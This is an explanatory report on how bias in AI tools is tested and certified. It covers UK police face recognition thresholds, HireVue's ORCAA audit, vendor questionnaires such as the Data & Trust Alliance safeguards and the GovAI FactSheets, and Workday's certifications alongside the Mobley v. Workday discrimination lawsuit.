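In 2022, Home Office tests had already shown that the upgraded software found seven times as many correct matches as before, but also produced more false positives for women than for men. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition* reports that a year later Tony Mansfield, a scientist at the laboratory, told MPs that another system, used by the Metropolitan Police, became biased against Black people at low thresholds. He believed that the police did not use those settings. The force cited the laboratory's findings as evidence that its technology was free of bias. Pete Fussey, a researcher who had reviewed the force's use of face recognition, objected that there was too little data to support this.

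The draft results for Cognitec reached the Home Office in March 2024. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, policing minister Sarah Jones (2026) said that ministers first heard of the bias that October. Police chiefs had learned of it in September, according to internal documents seen by Wilding and Boffey, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced results of limited benefit, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

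The two percentages count all potential matches, true and false, so they do not show how many true leads the police lost. In the laboratory, searches found 92% of the people who were in the database even at a threshold of 0.9, but the police lost three-quarters of their results. Many of the lost results may have been false, or true matches may score much lower on CCTV pictures than on the volunteers' photographs. Forces could have checked by rerunning old searches in which they had since confirmed the person's identity and counting the correct matches at each threshold.

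The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced bias by race, age and sex. Fussey called convenience "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". The police have a stronger argument than convenience, since a missed match can leave a violent offender unidentified, but its strength depends on how many of the lost leads identified the right person.

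### Human review as a safeguard

The Home Office's main defence is that the algorithm doesn't make the decisions. An operator and an investigator must both examine a match, and they need other evidence before they act. After the test, police chiefs reissued their training and guidance. According to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025.

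The laboratory did not test human review, so its results do not show how many false matches officers catch. Officers do miss some. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary 100 miles away in a city he had never visited. The software had matched his custody photograph to CCTV footage of another man of South Asian heritage. Choudhury said the suspect looked about ten years younger and had no beard. Police held Choudhury for almost ten hours.

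Thames Valley Police, the force investigating the burglary, told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that the force also defended the arrest as lawful because officers had made their own visual comparison. In another case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested after he appeared 32nd on a list of suggested matches.

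These two cases are a reason to doubt that review makes the threshold unimportant, though neither proves that a higher threshold would have prevented the arrest. A similarity search selects people who look like the suspect, so the reviewer has to reject the faces that are easiest to confuse with the suspect's. A lower threshold gives the reviewer more such faces to reject.

### How the regulators responded

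The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, learned of the bias about a week before the results appeared on 4 December 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner said it was disappointing not to have been told earlier, given the office's regular contact with the Home Office and police. William Webster, the biometrics commissioner (not the Webster who tested chatbots on résumés), said proper oversight required such research to be published promptly.

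The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had deployed the technology "without adequate safeguards in place". It knew of no one who had suffered as a result, but said this was "more by luck than design". It made the statement before Choudhury's arrest.

None of these responses forced the police to change the threshold. The Home Office asked the police inspectorate to examine whether the bias had affected anyone, and the inspection was due to begin by the end of March 2026. In March, the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) said its discussions with the Home Office were continuing. In August, the ICO published a wider report on police face recognition. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reported that the ICO's audits had found a mixed record on data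 protection.

### The replacement algorithm

Cognitec released the tested version, 5.5, in 2020. By the time the results appeared, the company was selling version 5.9, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The results are therefore weak evidence about Cognitec's current product, but they were relevant to the police, who were still using the old version.

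The Home Office had meanwhile chosen a new supplier, the French company Idemia, in a competition that considered the performance of the bidders' algorithms. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and almost the same database. Idemia scores similarity on a different scale. The laboratory left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, who scored about as high as two photographs of one person. In the remaining comparisons, no two photographs of different people scored above 3,051, and no two of the same person scored below 3,981. Any threshold between those scores gave perfect results for every group.

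Outside that range, differences reappeared:

| Idemia threshold | Overall result | Black women | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,010 | 5.0% false positives | 9.1% | 3.2% | 3.8% |
| 3,500 | No errors | No errors | No errors | No errors |
| 7,727 | 95.0% true positives | 90.2% | 94.3% | 96.0% |

Even at a poor setting, Idemia's algorithm is better than the old one from Cognitec. When Idemia's overall false positive rate was 2%, its rate was 2.4% for Black volunteers and 1.5% for white volunteers. Cognitec's software, at a similar overall rate of 2.7%, had a rate of 5.5% for Black volunteers and 0.04% for white volunteers.

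The perfect result applies only to 401 people, good photographs and a small database. A set of 19 million images will include more strangers who look alike, which could push the highest false score above 3,051. Blurred CCTV could push the lowest true score below 3,981. If the ranges of false and true scores overlap, no threshold will be free of errors, and the police will again have to choose between false matches and missed ones.

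In March 2026 Jones told Parliament that the government would spend £26 million on the new national system, and that police would test it in operation before any decision on rollout. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had just asked whether police would have to keep to the settings without significant bias. Parallel Parliament's *Police* says the Home Office requires an independent test of any face recognition system it funds, so that police "can" operate it at settings with negligible bias. The Home Office does not tell them which setting to use. Jones said a chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, balancing fairness against the need to find true matches. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test adds that police can change the settings later as a matter of operational policy. If they lowered the threshold from 3,500 to 2,010, they would still be using the tested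 product, but at a setting where it returned an innocent person in one of every 11 searches for Black women who were not in the database.

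## HireVue and the questionnaires buyers send to vendors

The tests of British police software gave error rates for each group, though the police could choose a setting at which those rates were poor. In 2021 HireVue, a Utah company that sells video interviews and other hiring tests, published an audit with no error rates or impact ratios for any group. HireVue quoted a sentence from the audit in a press release, and critics accused it of turning a narrow review into publicity.

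Meanwhile, large employers and public agencies were starting to write their own lists of questions about bias. A questionnaire lets the buyer choose what to ask about, but the vendor still writes the answers, and few buyers can check them.

### What HireVue announced

EPIC, a privacy group, had already accused HireVue of falsely denying that it used face recognition and of judging applicants' appearance with a secret algorithm.

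On 12 January 2021 HireVue (2021) announced the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue quoted ORCAA's conclusion that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also said that in early 2020, independently of the audit, it had stopped building visual analysis into new assessments.

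The word in brackets widened the claim. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2021) begins the sentence with "The assessments", referring to one product, a set of ready-made tests for students and other early-career applicants. HireVue named that product in its next sentence but called it "a representative use case", whereas ORCAA had written that it was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall". The audit did not cover custom assessments, which HireVue builds to predict an outcome the client chooses, such as sales.

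In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, defended the description, saying that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single case and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with the tests most candidates took. Even if it did, an employer buying a custom test had no audit of that test. According to Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021), only about 20% of HireVue's customers used automated scoring at the time, and the rest had people review the videos.

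### What the audit examined

In the case ORCAA studied, applicants answered questions on a webcam and played games. Software scored them on eight qualities, such as adaptability and problem solving, and ranked them. The highest-ranked went on to an in-person interview, the employer rejected the lowest-ranked, and a person reviewed the rest.

ORCAA described its method as an extended conversation. In April and May 2020 it read HireVue's documents. It also asked HireVue staff, a client, a fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software could fail and how that would affect them. ORCAA and HireVue then ranked the concerns and drew up a list of tasks.

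This approach can find problems that an impact ratio would miss. HireVue set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little to analyse. Work prompted by the audit showed that HireVue set aside a larger share of videos from some ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". HireVue responded by letting the software score short answers, which closed the gap. ORCAA did not report whether the affected candidates then got better or worse scores.

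For bias in the scores themselves, ORCAA relied on HireVue's account of its own testing. HireVue calculated impact ratios by sex, age, race and ethnicity, and accepted a ratio above 0.8 if the sample had at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. It could treat a ratio slightly below 0.8 as inconclusive if two other measures were reassuring. With pass rates p₁ and p₂ for the two groups, these are

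Odds ratio = (p₂ ÷ (1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)), which should be between 0.7 and 1.4

Cohen's h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂), which should be between −0.2 and 0.2

Suppose a test passes 20% of men and 15.5% of women. The impact ratio is 0.78, the odds ratio is 0.73 and h is 0.12, so HireVue could call the evidence of a practically important gap inconclusive. It could do so even if 5,000 men and 5,000 women had taken the test, which would give a z of 5.9 and make chance a very unlikely explanation. HireVue's policy was to withhold a test only if the gap was both practically and statistically significant. In less clear cases, it would advise the client not to use the test to reject people, and the client could presumably ignore the advice. Without the actual ratios, a buyer can't tell how many of HireVue's tests were among these less clear cases.

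ORCAA also concluded that the scores were accurate, meaning that the software predicted the scores trained human reviewers would have given, or that candidates would have achieved in psychometric tests. ORCAA did not compare the scores with job performance. If the human reviewers undervalued people with a certain accent, software that copied them perfectly would do the same. HireVue had compared native with non-native English speakers, but had not yet looked at regional accents.

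ORCAA wrote that its work was "not a comprehensive audit" of HireVue's algorithms, and that it had accepted HireVue's word on which fixes the company had made.

### The criticism and HireVue's reply

Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, made the most detailed criticism in Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*. He objected that ORCAA had examined only the documentation of one assessment, without analysing HireVue's data or testing its models, and that HireVue had misrepresented the result. He thought the pymetrics audit of the same period was much more thorough because its auditors had worked with code and data. He suggested that under proper professional standards, ORCAA's work might count as a case study or a review instead of an audit. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* quotes his view that HireVue was more interested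 in "favorable press than legitimate introspection".

HireVue replied that it had made the report public and that its press release specified the scenario ORCAA had audited. Zuloaga told The Markup that the company had not limited the auditors' access, and that ORCAA had chosen to focus on how the algorithm affects people. O'Neil declined to discuss the audit. If Zuloaga is right, HireVue was not responsible for the lack of technical testing. But Engler also complained that HireVue had put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement, which weakens the company's claim of openness. *ORCAA's audit of HireVue is live* (Appel, 2021) sent readers to HireVue for a copy.

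Others saw a problem with auditing in general. Ryan Carrier, the director of ForHumanity, said in HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022) that the reports for HireVue and pymetrics were not audits but "a consulting gig", because the field had no standards. ForHumanity runs a certification course for auditors, so it would benefit if the field adopted standards.

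### Why vendors commission audits

HireVue said in *Industry leadership* that it had hired outside auditors to meet its own ethical principles and legal standards such as European data protection law. HireVue (2021) published a second audit, by Landers Workforce Science, on the psychology behind its tests. HireVue (2023) announced in January that DCI would audit its algorithms under New York City's law.

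HireVue's later marketing states the commercial reason more directly. Its *Speed without science is a liability* told employers that they need hiring systems that "legal teams approve", and that trust makes large-scale adoption possible. On this view, an audit helps persuade the customer's lawyers to approve a purchase.

Lawyers can also lead a vendor to avoid an audit. O'Neil told The Markup that potential clients most often turned ORCAA down because they would lose "plausible deniability" if it found a problem they could not fix. Vendors that expect a bad result are therefore less likely to commission an audit, so the published audits probably make the market look better than it is.

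HireVue had at least named a standard, the four-fifths rule. It was one of three vendors whose websites cited the rule, according to a survey by Raghavan and colleagues. The 2020 version of the survey covers 18 companies. Other vendors were vaguer. Knockri, which analyses video interviews, said its AI was unbiased because its "full spectrum database" contained no benchmark of an ideal candidate. PredictiveHire's website said that "AI bias is testable, hence fixable".

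All the vendors that made concrete claims relied on equal outcomes and the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and colleagues suggest that this approach appealed to employers who wanted to avoid legal risk, since employers are responsible for their hiring decisions. But 15 of the 18 vendors offered tests adapted to each client, so an employer would have to ask whether a general claim on a vendor's website applied to the version it received.

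### The employers' questionnaire

In December 2021 a group of large companies published a common way of asking. Data & Trust Alliance's *Leading Employers Adopt Criteria To Mitigate Algorithmic Bias In Workforce Decisions* (2021) names 13 adopters, including Walmart, IBM, Meta and General Motors, which together employed more than 3.5 million people. Their Algorithmic Bias Safeguards consist of 55 questions in 13 categories, with a scorecard and training material for staff. The subjects include:

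- the vendor's training data and the design of its models
- how the vendor tests for bias, and what it does when it finds some
- who is accountable, and how much the vendor discloses
- the vendor's commitments on AI ethics and diversity

The last subject concerns the company more than the product. A vendor with a diverse staff and a good ethics policy could still sell a test with a low impact ratio.

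The only evidence is what the vendor supplies. According to *Standards for Hiring Algorithms*, buyers convert the answers into scores to compare vendors, and the answers stay between the vendor and that customer. This privacy may encourage franker answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them or finding out whether a vendor has ever lost a sale because of a low score. Members of the Alliance don't have to use the questionnaire.

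Vendors helped refine the questions before publication. Frida Polli, the chief executive of the vendor pymetrics, praised the Alliance for working closely with vendors. Their involvement probably made the questions easier to answer, but a vendor has little reason to propose a question that its own product would fail.

In *Hiring Algorithms Can't Be Fixed by Employers Alone*, O'Neil called the initiative good news but criticised it because it "sets no specific, binding standards". Without a threshold for discrimination, she argued, the safeguards would not guard against anything. She did not want the four-fifths rule as the threshold, because it allows a filter to pass 5% of white candidates and 4% of Black ones, and software that optimises for the rule will tend to end up close to the limit. She proposed that workers' advocates and employers set binding standards together. She acknowledged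 that her auditing business would gain if companies spent more on scrutiny.

### The public agencies' FactSheet and contract

US state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition in 2023, and more than 600 public organisations have joined. It offers members an AI FactSheet, which vendors fill in, and a standard contract addendum. The coalition compares the FactSheet to the "nutrition facts" on food.

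GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* asks vendors directly: "What biases does the tool exhibit and how does it handle that bias?" These are the main questions that bear on bias:

| Subject | What the vendor has to explain | What it can offer as an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bias in the tool | Which biases it has and how it handles them | A description covering, for example, race, gender, disability or sampling bias |
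| Management of bias | How it manages bias effectively | Ways to monitor bias, or settings that change it |
| Studies | Whether the vendor or an independent party has studied bias, accuracy or disparate impact, and whether the agency can see the study | A bias impact report, an algorithmic impact report or something else, with methods and results |
| Complaints | How an agency can report bias or discrimination | A way to flag decisions or review past ones |
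| Performance | Which metrics it uses and its current results | Any metrics the vendor chooses |

The question about studies is the most useful, because it covers methods and results. But vendors can cite their own study or answer that nobody has done one. The form does not require an impact ratio, error rates by group or a minimum sample. The vendors of two résumé screeners, one with an impact ratio of 0.95 and the other with a ratio of 0.5, could both truthfully answer that they manage bias through human review.

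The contract addendum carries more weight because a city can enforce it. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports that the addendum requires the vendor to plan for AI incidents, remedy them, and give the government a way to monitor and audit performance. Most of the cities studied planned to adopt only the parts that mattered most to them.

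Few public contracts seem to have many provisions of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from Utah, California and Florida. About 2.4% of them, or roughly 90, dealt with fairness and accountability, a category that includes bans on discrimination and requirements to test for bias. Even if no contract had more than one, over half of the contracts would have had none.

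### How an answer becomes a sales document

The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet has 23 questions, and a vendor can give every agency the same answers. If 300 agencies each sent 23 questions of their own, the vendor would have to write 6,900 answers. Companies that join the coalition's registry promise to complete and maintain a FactSheet for each AI system they intend to sell to government, according to its registration form. Agencies can also put the FactSheet on their own letterhead, as in Sacramento County's *AI FactSheet*, which credits an earlier design by IBM.

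The coalition keeps completed forms in a searchable public registry, so a FactSheet may be the first thing a potential customer reads about a product. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Vendors often described the form as a chance to stand out from competitors. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it and valued any exposure, especially for a small company.

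This helps spread disclosure, because a vendor that prepares a FactSheet for one large city can give it to a small town that would never have asked. But the answers have to suit every buyer, and they describe the product in general, not the settings, data or residents of a particular place. If agencies accept a paragraph about human review, competing vendors will learn to supply one. New York University researcher Mona Sloane saw the same thing happening with audits. In NYU Tandon's *Workplace AI vendors, employers rush to set bias auditing bar*, she described a race to set the standard "by way of doing it" before any government agency could define one.

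Vendors of hiring tests have standard documents too. HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) says that employers make the final decision, so a candidate who wants to challenge it must go to the employer. A buyer who relies on such a document for reassurance may therefore be accepting responsibility for the outcome. Employers can also pass these documents on. Standard Chartered, the bank that posts pymetrics' audit claims, also posts BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), with an introduction that calls Harver's tools "fair and unbiased".

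### What vendors wrote on their FactSheets

Kuehnert and colleagues scored 39 completed FactSheets for how much they disclosed, using a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets getting the top score. Twenty-two got the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".

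More than half of the vendors (21) reported no performance results. Of these, 18 named or alluded to a metric but gave no figures. Others gave a figure without describing the test, such as "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which made it impossible to interpret. None of the vendors that reported results had used a public dataset, so buyers could not compare products. Asked about performance, one vendor said that its product cut the time staff spent writing reports by 70% to 90%, which is unrelated to bias.

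These scores measure disclosure rather than fairness, since a vendor may have tested its product thoroughly and written little about it. Many of the products, such as tools for processing permits, also have a less obvious connection with bias than a hiring test does. The vendors had all volunteered to take part, so those outside the coalition may disclose even less.

Vendors gave several reasons for their caution. Anything they send to a public agency may become available under freedom of information laws, and one worried that it "could get right into your competitor's hands". Another said of the company's methods, "that's our edge". Many also build on a language model from a company such as OpenAI and do not know what data went into it, so they could not answer some questions.

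The coalition mainly checks whether the forms are complete, so its review does not make up for these gaps. It leaves each agency to judge whether the answers are accurate or technically sound.

### Whether buyers check the answers

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Many had trouble using vendors' answers. A privacy manager in a large city said her department asked vendors for performance statistics but did not know what counted as a good result. Smaller cities were often less prepared, and some employees did not know which questions to ask. When one city bought a chatbot, it did not discuss inaccurate answers with the vendor.

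When vendors declined to complete FactSheets or answer other basic questions, they often cited intellectual property. Three of the employees said vendors had refused to provide separate accuracy figures for different groups, such as demographic groups. A buyer would need at least these figures to check a claim of equal error rates.

One IT director turned down an AI product after the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". Her city required every AI purchase to pass a review, and its policy treated that answer as unacceptable. In other cities, reviewers had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

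Buyers also make many purchases without asking these questions. Cities often let staff buy cheap software without a formal tender, or join a contract that another government has already negotiated. Free and donated tools may get no review either. Some vendors add AI features to software that a city already uses and cannot easily replace. Joint purchasing can give small agencies more bargaining power, as the Federation of American Scientists points out, but every agency that joins also inherits the first contract's wording and omissions.

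A few buyers did their own testing. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked well, but the vendor provided neither results nor advice on how to measure them, so employees developed their own metrics. Others thought testing was the vendor's job. Johnson and colleagues' sample leaned towards large cities and relied on personal introductions, so it does not show how common any of this is. Most local governments are smaller and would probably find independent testing harder.

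The questions can still help a buyer who follows up on the answers. One city ruled out using a vendor's drones where they were inaccurate because the vendor had been open about their limits. An agency employee told Kuehnert and colleagues that a vendor had given an honest but imperfect answer because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". The researchers recommend treating the FactSheet as the start of a conversation, with audits, trials or tests to follow. If a vendor says it handles bias through human review, the buyer could then ask who does the reviewing and how often they overrule the software.

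Many agencies would prefer someone else to do this work. They often use security and management certificates as a rough guide to a vendor's quality, and some employees wanted an outside body to certify AI products. The coalition has discussed awarding vendors a badge based on the quality of their FactSheets. Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to base certification on the forms alone. Under a scoring system like theirs, a vendor could get the highest score by describing in detail a test that its product had failed.

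## Workday: certificates of good procedure and a discrimination lawsuit

Some of the agencies that struggled to check vendors' answers used management certificates as a rough guide to quality. Workday, a California company that sells personnel software to large employers, does well by that measure. It holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and an outside firm has attested that it follows NIST's framework for AI risks. It is also the defendant in *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in which job applicants allege that its screening tools discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. The certificate and the attestation concern Workday's procedures, so they do little to show whether its tools discriminate.

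### What a management-system auditor checks

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from December 2023. A company that wants the certificate has to:

- decide which of its products and activities the certificate will cover
- write an AI policy and set its own objectives
- assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on individuals and groups
- choose safeguards, and justify leaving out any that the standard lists
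- monitor the results, audit itself and correct failures

An auditor from the certifying firm reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether the company does what the documents describe. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter visit each year.

Bias should come up when the company assesses effects on groups, but the standard sets no maximum gap between them. Suppose one vendor measures an impact ratio of 0.6, investigates, finds no better model, and records a manager's decision to accept the risk. Another has a ratio of 0.95 but has never written anything down. Only the first could earn the certificate. This makes some sense, because the second vendor might not notice if its next version were much worse. But a buyer couldn't use the certificate to work out which product has the smaller gap today.

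NIST's voluntary framework, published in 2023, has four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). It recommends that organisations evaluate bias and document the results, but again sets no pass mark. NIST does not certify anyone against it, so an attestation is a private firm's opinion of a company's practices. In its face recognition tests, by contrast, NIST runs the software itself and publishes the error rates.

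CertifAIEd, a programme of the engineering association IEEE, assesses a particular system in a particular use, which is nearer to what a buyer wants to know. Its assessors apply criteria on algorithmic bias and ask for evidence of how the developer looks for unwanted bias and limits it. But the programme has no single limit on group disparities for all products, so a buyer would still need to ask which measure the assessor accepted and what the result was.

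### A test on Workday's own applicants

Workday has published one analysis of outcomes, for Spotlight, a tool that grades applicants from A to D by how well they match a job's requirements. Workday acquired Spotlight when it bought the company HiredScore in 2024. Workday's *Responsible AI and Bias Mitigation for HiredScore Spotlight* reports that an outside firm, Secretariat, finished the analysis in March 2026 and found "no evidence of disparate impact" in the impact ratios.

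The data came from people who had applied to work at Workday. Secretariat used six months of applications from US residents for jobs around New York City, limited to the five job profiles with the most applications. It left out anyone who had not given their race or gender. Workday acknowledges that outcomes may differ for other employers. A hospital that uses Spotlight to hire nurses, for example, has different applicants and job requirements. The description of the method mentions race and gender but not age or disability, which are also at issue in the lawsuit.

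As with the median scores in New York's audits, the result could also depend on the cutoff an employer uses. An employer that interviews only people with an A may have a much lower impact ratio than one that also considers people with a B.

HiredScore has said that it doesn't believe New York City's law covers its tools but that it audits them anyway. Workday's *Responsible AI at HiredScore* also lists "inclusion" in the Data & Trust Alliance's safeguards. These are the employers' questionnaire described earlier, and inclusion alone doesn't show how well a vendor answered it.

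When New York City was drafting its rules, Workday argued for less disclosure. In its *Public Comments on Proposed Rule Amendments* (2023), the company asked the city to let employers use internal auditors, to drop combinations of race and sex, and to replace the published impact ratios with a summary statement on any adverse impact. It called AI auditing an "immature" field with no professional body to set criteria or police unethical auditors. It also warned that fear of misinterpretation could lead employers to test less candidly.

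The complaint about auditors was reasonable, and Gerchick and colleagues later found evidence for it in New York's audits, including random scores and inconsistent comparison groups. But they found these problems because employers had to publish the numbers. If employers had published only a summary statement, no outsider could have noticed that an auditor had divided by the wrong group's rate.

### Self-assessment under the EU's AI Act

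The European Union's AI Act classes software for recruiting and screening applicants as high-risk. A vendor of such software must manage risks, document its system, and examine its data for biases that could lead to discrimination. The vendor normally carries out the required assessment itself, then declares that the product complies with the act and attaches the CE marking, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. A buyer could easily think the marking means that an outside body has tested the product.

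Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) explain in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* that employers also have duties under the act, such as ensuring human oversight, monitoring outcomes and telling applicants about the screening. Nobody has to meet a numerical target. Galdón-Clavell (2026) points out in *Applied and Filtered* that EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact, but has no equivalent of the four-fifths rule.

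These duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but a package of changes agreed in May moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to Galdón-Clavell. European standards bodies have been working out what the duties mean in practice. Their standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, was still a draft in 2025. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a provider that presumption.

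### How the case against Workday developed

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and got none of them. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, according to the radio station Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026). His résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs argue could have revealed his race to the software.

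Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024, with permission to amend it. Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2024) reports that she found Mobley's own experience insufficient to show a broad disparity. According to figures the plaintiffs later cited, employers using Workday's recruiting software received about 356 million applications and made 27 million job offers in 2024. If every application had the average 7.6% chance of success, a person who applied for 100 jobs would have a 0.04% chance of getting no offers. With half that chance per application, the figure rises to 2%. Among millions of applicants, some will get no offers from 100 applications without any discrimination, so the plaintiffs need to compare groups rather than rely on one person's rejections.

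In July 2024, Lin allowed the amended complaint to proceed on a theory that could also apply to other vendors of hiring software. Federal job discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and their agents. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that Lin did not accept that Workday was an employment agency, since nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that Workday was an agent of its customers, who had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) repeats her reasoning that the software was "not simply implementing in a rote way the criteria that employers set forth". At this stage she had to assume that the allegations were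 true.

In the 2025 order, Lin provisionally let people aged 40 and over join the age claim as a "collective". She reasoned that common evidence could establish whether Workday's scores put older applicants at a disadvantage, even if employers give the scores different weights. Workday had to identify the customers that used HiredScore's AI features so that their applicants could join too (Charap and Houri, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined.

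On 22 June 2026, Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination law to go ahead, even for people who live and applied for jobs in other states. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that, under a 2023 decision of the state's supreme court, an agent is directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employer is liable. If the ruling stands, other vendors that build hiring software in California could face similar claims from applicants across the country.

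Lin also let stand a claim that the software can screen out disabled people through signs such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants that one plaintiff had added without permission.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

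### Workday's defence

Workday argues that it only supplies software and made none of the hiring decisions at issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The company says that each employer chooses whether to turn on the disputed features and how to configure them, and that recruiters and managers decide whom to reject. Two different companies built the features and trained them on different data.

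This defence is hard to reconcile with Workday's marketing. In 2025 Workday told the court that it "does not recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess" applicants' likelihood of success. The complaint quotes a claim on its website that it can reduce hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Lin also noted that Workday's Candidate Skills Match rates how well an applicant fits a job, from "strong" to "low". She answered Workday that software can participate in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone.

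Workday has a stronger argument about who was affected. The collective includes only people whom its AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened, and the company says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. In the plaintiffs' declarations, 112 employers had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. Workday adds that applicants reported the same rejection or silence from both kinds of employer. That makes it harder to infer anything from individual rejections, but it does not rule out a disparity. A proper test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants with and without the features.

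Nobody has published such a comparison for this case, and the plaintiffs may be unable to make one. Workday says their expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contained no ages. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records. She found that Workday did not control the records because its standard contract gives each customer ownership of its data (CDF Labor Law, 2026). But when the plaintiffs asked some customers directly, those customers told them to get the data from Workday.

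Workday had pointed out the same limit in 2023, when it cautioned New York City against assuming that vendors can use their customers' historical data. The restriction protects applicants' privacy, but it also means that a vendor can sell one product to thousands of employers while neither the vendor nor any single employer has the data to measure the product's overall effect.

### Bias tests as evidence

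Workday has tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the results. In the same May 2026 order, Beeler held that attorney–client privilege protects the test data, code and results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday's lawyers had selected the data, and that the testing was done for legal advice rather than for business or regulatory purposes.

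The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up this protection by promoting its testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet" and by sharing Spotlight test data with an outside auditor. Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* reports that Beeler disagreed, partly because Workday had not argued in court that its tools were unbiased. Lin upheld the order on 24 June. According to PYMNTS's summary of an article by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, Workday did have to produce the historical data used in its bias audits.

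A vendor can therefore tell customers that it tests for bias while withholding the results from people who say the product harmed them. The week Lin upheld the order, Workday said in a statement that it tests its products rigorously "to confirm our tools do not harm protected groups", as Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. If Workday used its test results to argue this in court, it would risk having to disclose them.

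Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, recommends keeping bias tests done for legal advice separate from those done for regulators. Keeping the legal tests confidential may encourage companies that fear a lawsuit to look for problems. But it also lets a vendor learn privately where its product does badly and then commission a public audit of something else. Nothing in the case suggests that Workday did this. A buyer can guard against it by asking for the results of every bias test, published or not, on the version it will use.

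California's employment rules on automated decisions, in force since October 2025, give companies a reason to disclose good tests. Evidence of testing for bias, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim or a defence. A court can consider the quality, scope and date of the testing, what it found, and how the company responded. A certificate alone would do little to help an employer, because a management-system audit contains no results for the tool. The records behind the certificate might matter more. If a vendor's own assessment had identified a risk to older applicants and the vendor had done nothing, a plaintiff could use that document against it.

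Beeler did order Workday to give the plaintiffs the workforce reports it had submitted to federal agencies, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff. The reports could help show whether Workday knew of possible disparities, but they are a poor substitute for an impact ratio because they do not show how the software scored rejected applicants.

### What private plaintiffs and states can still do

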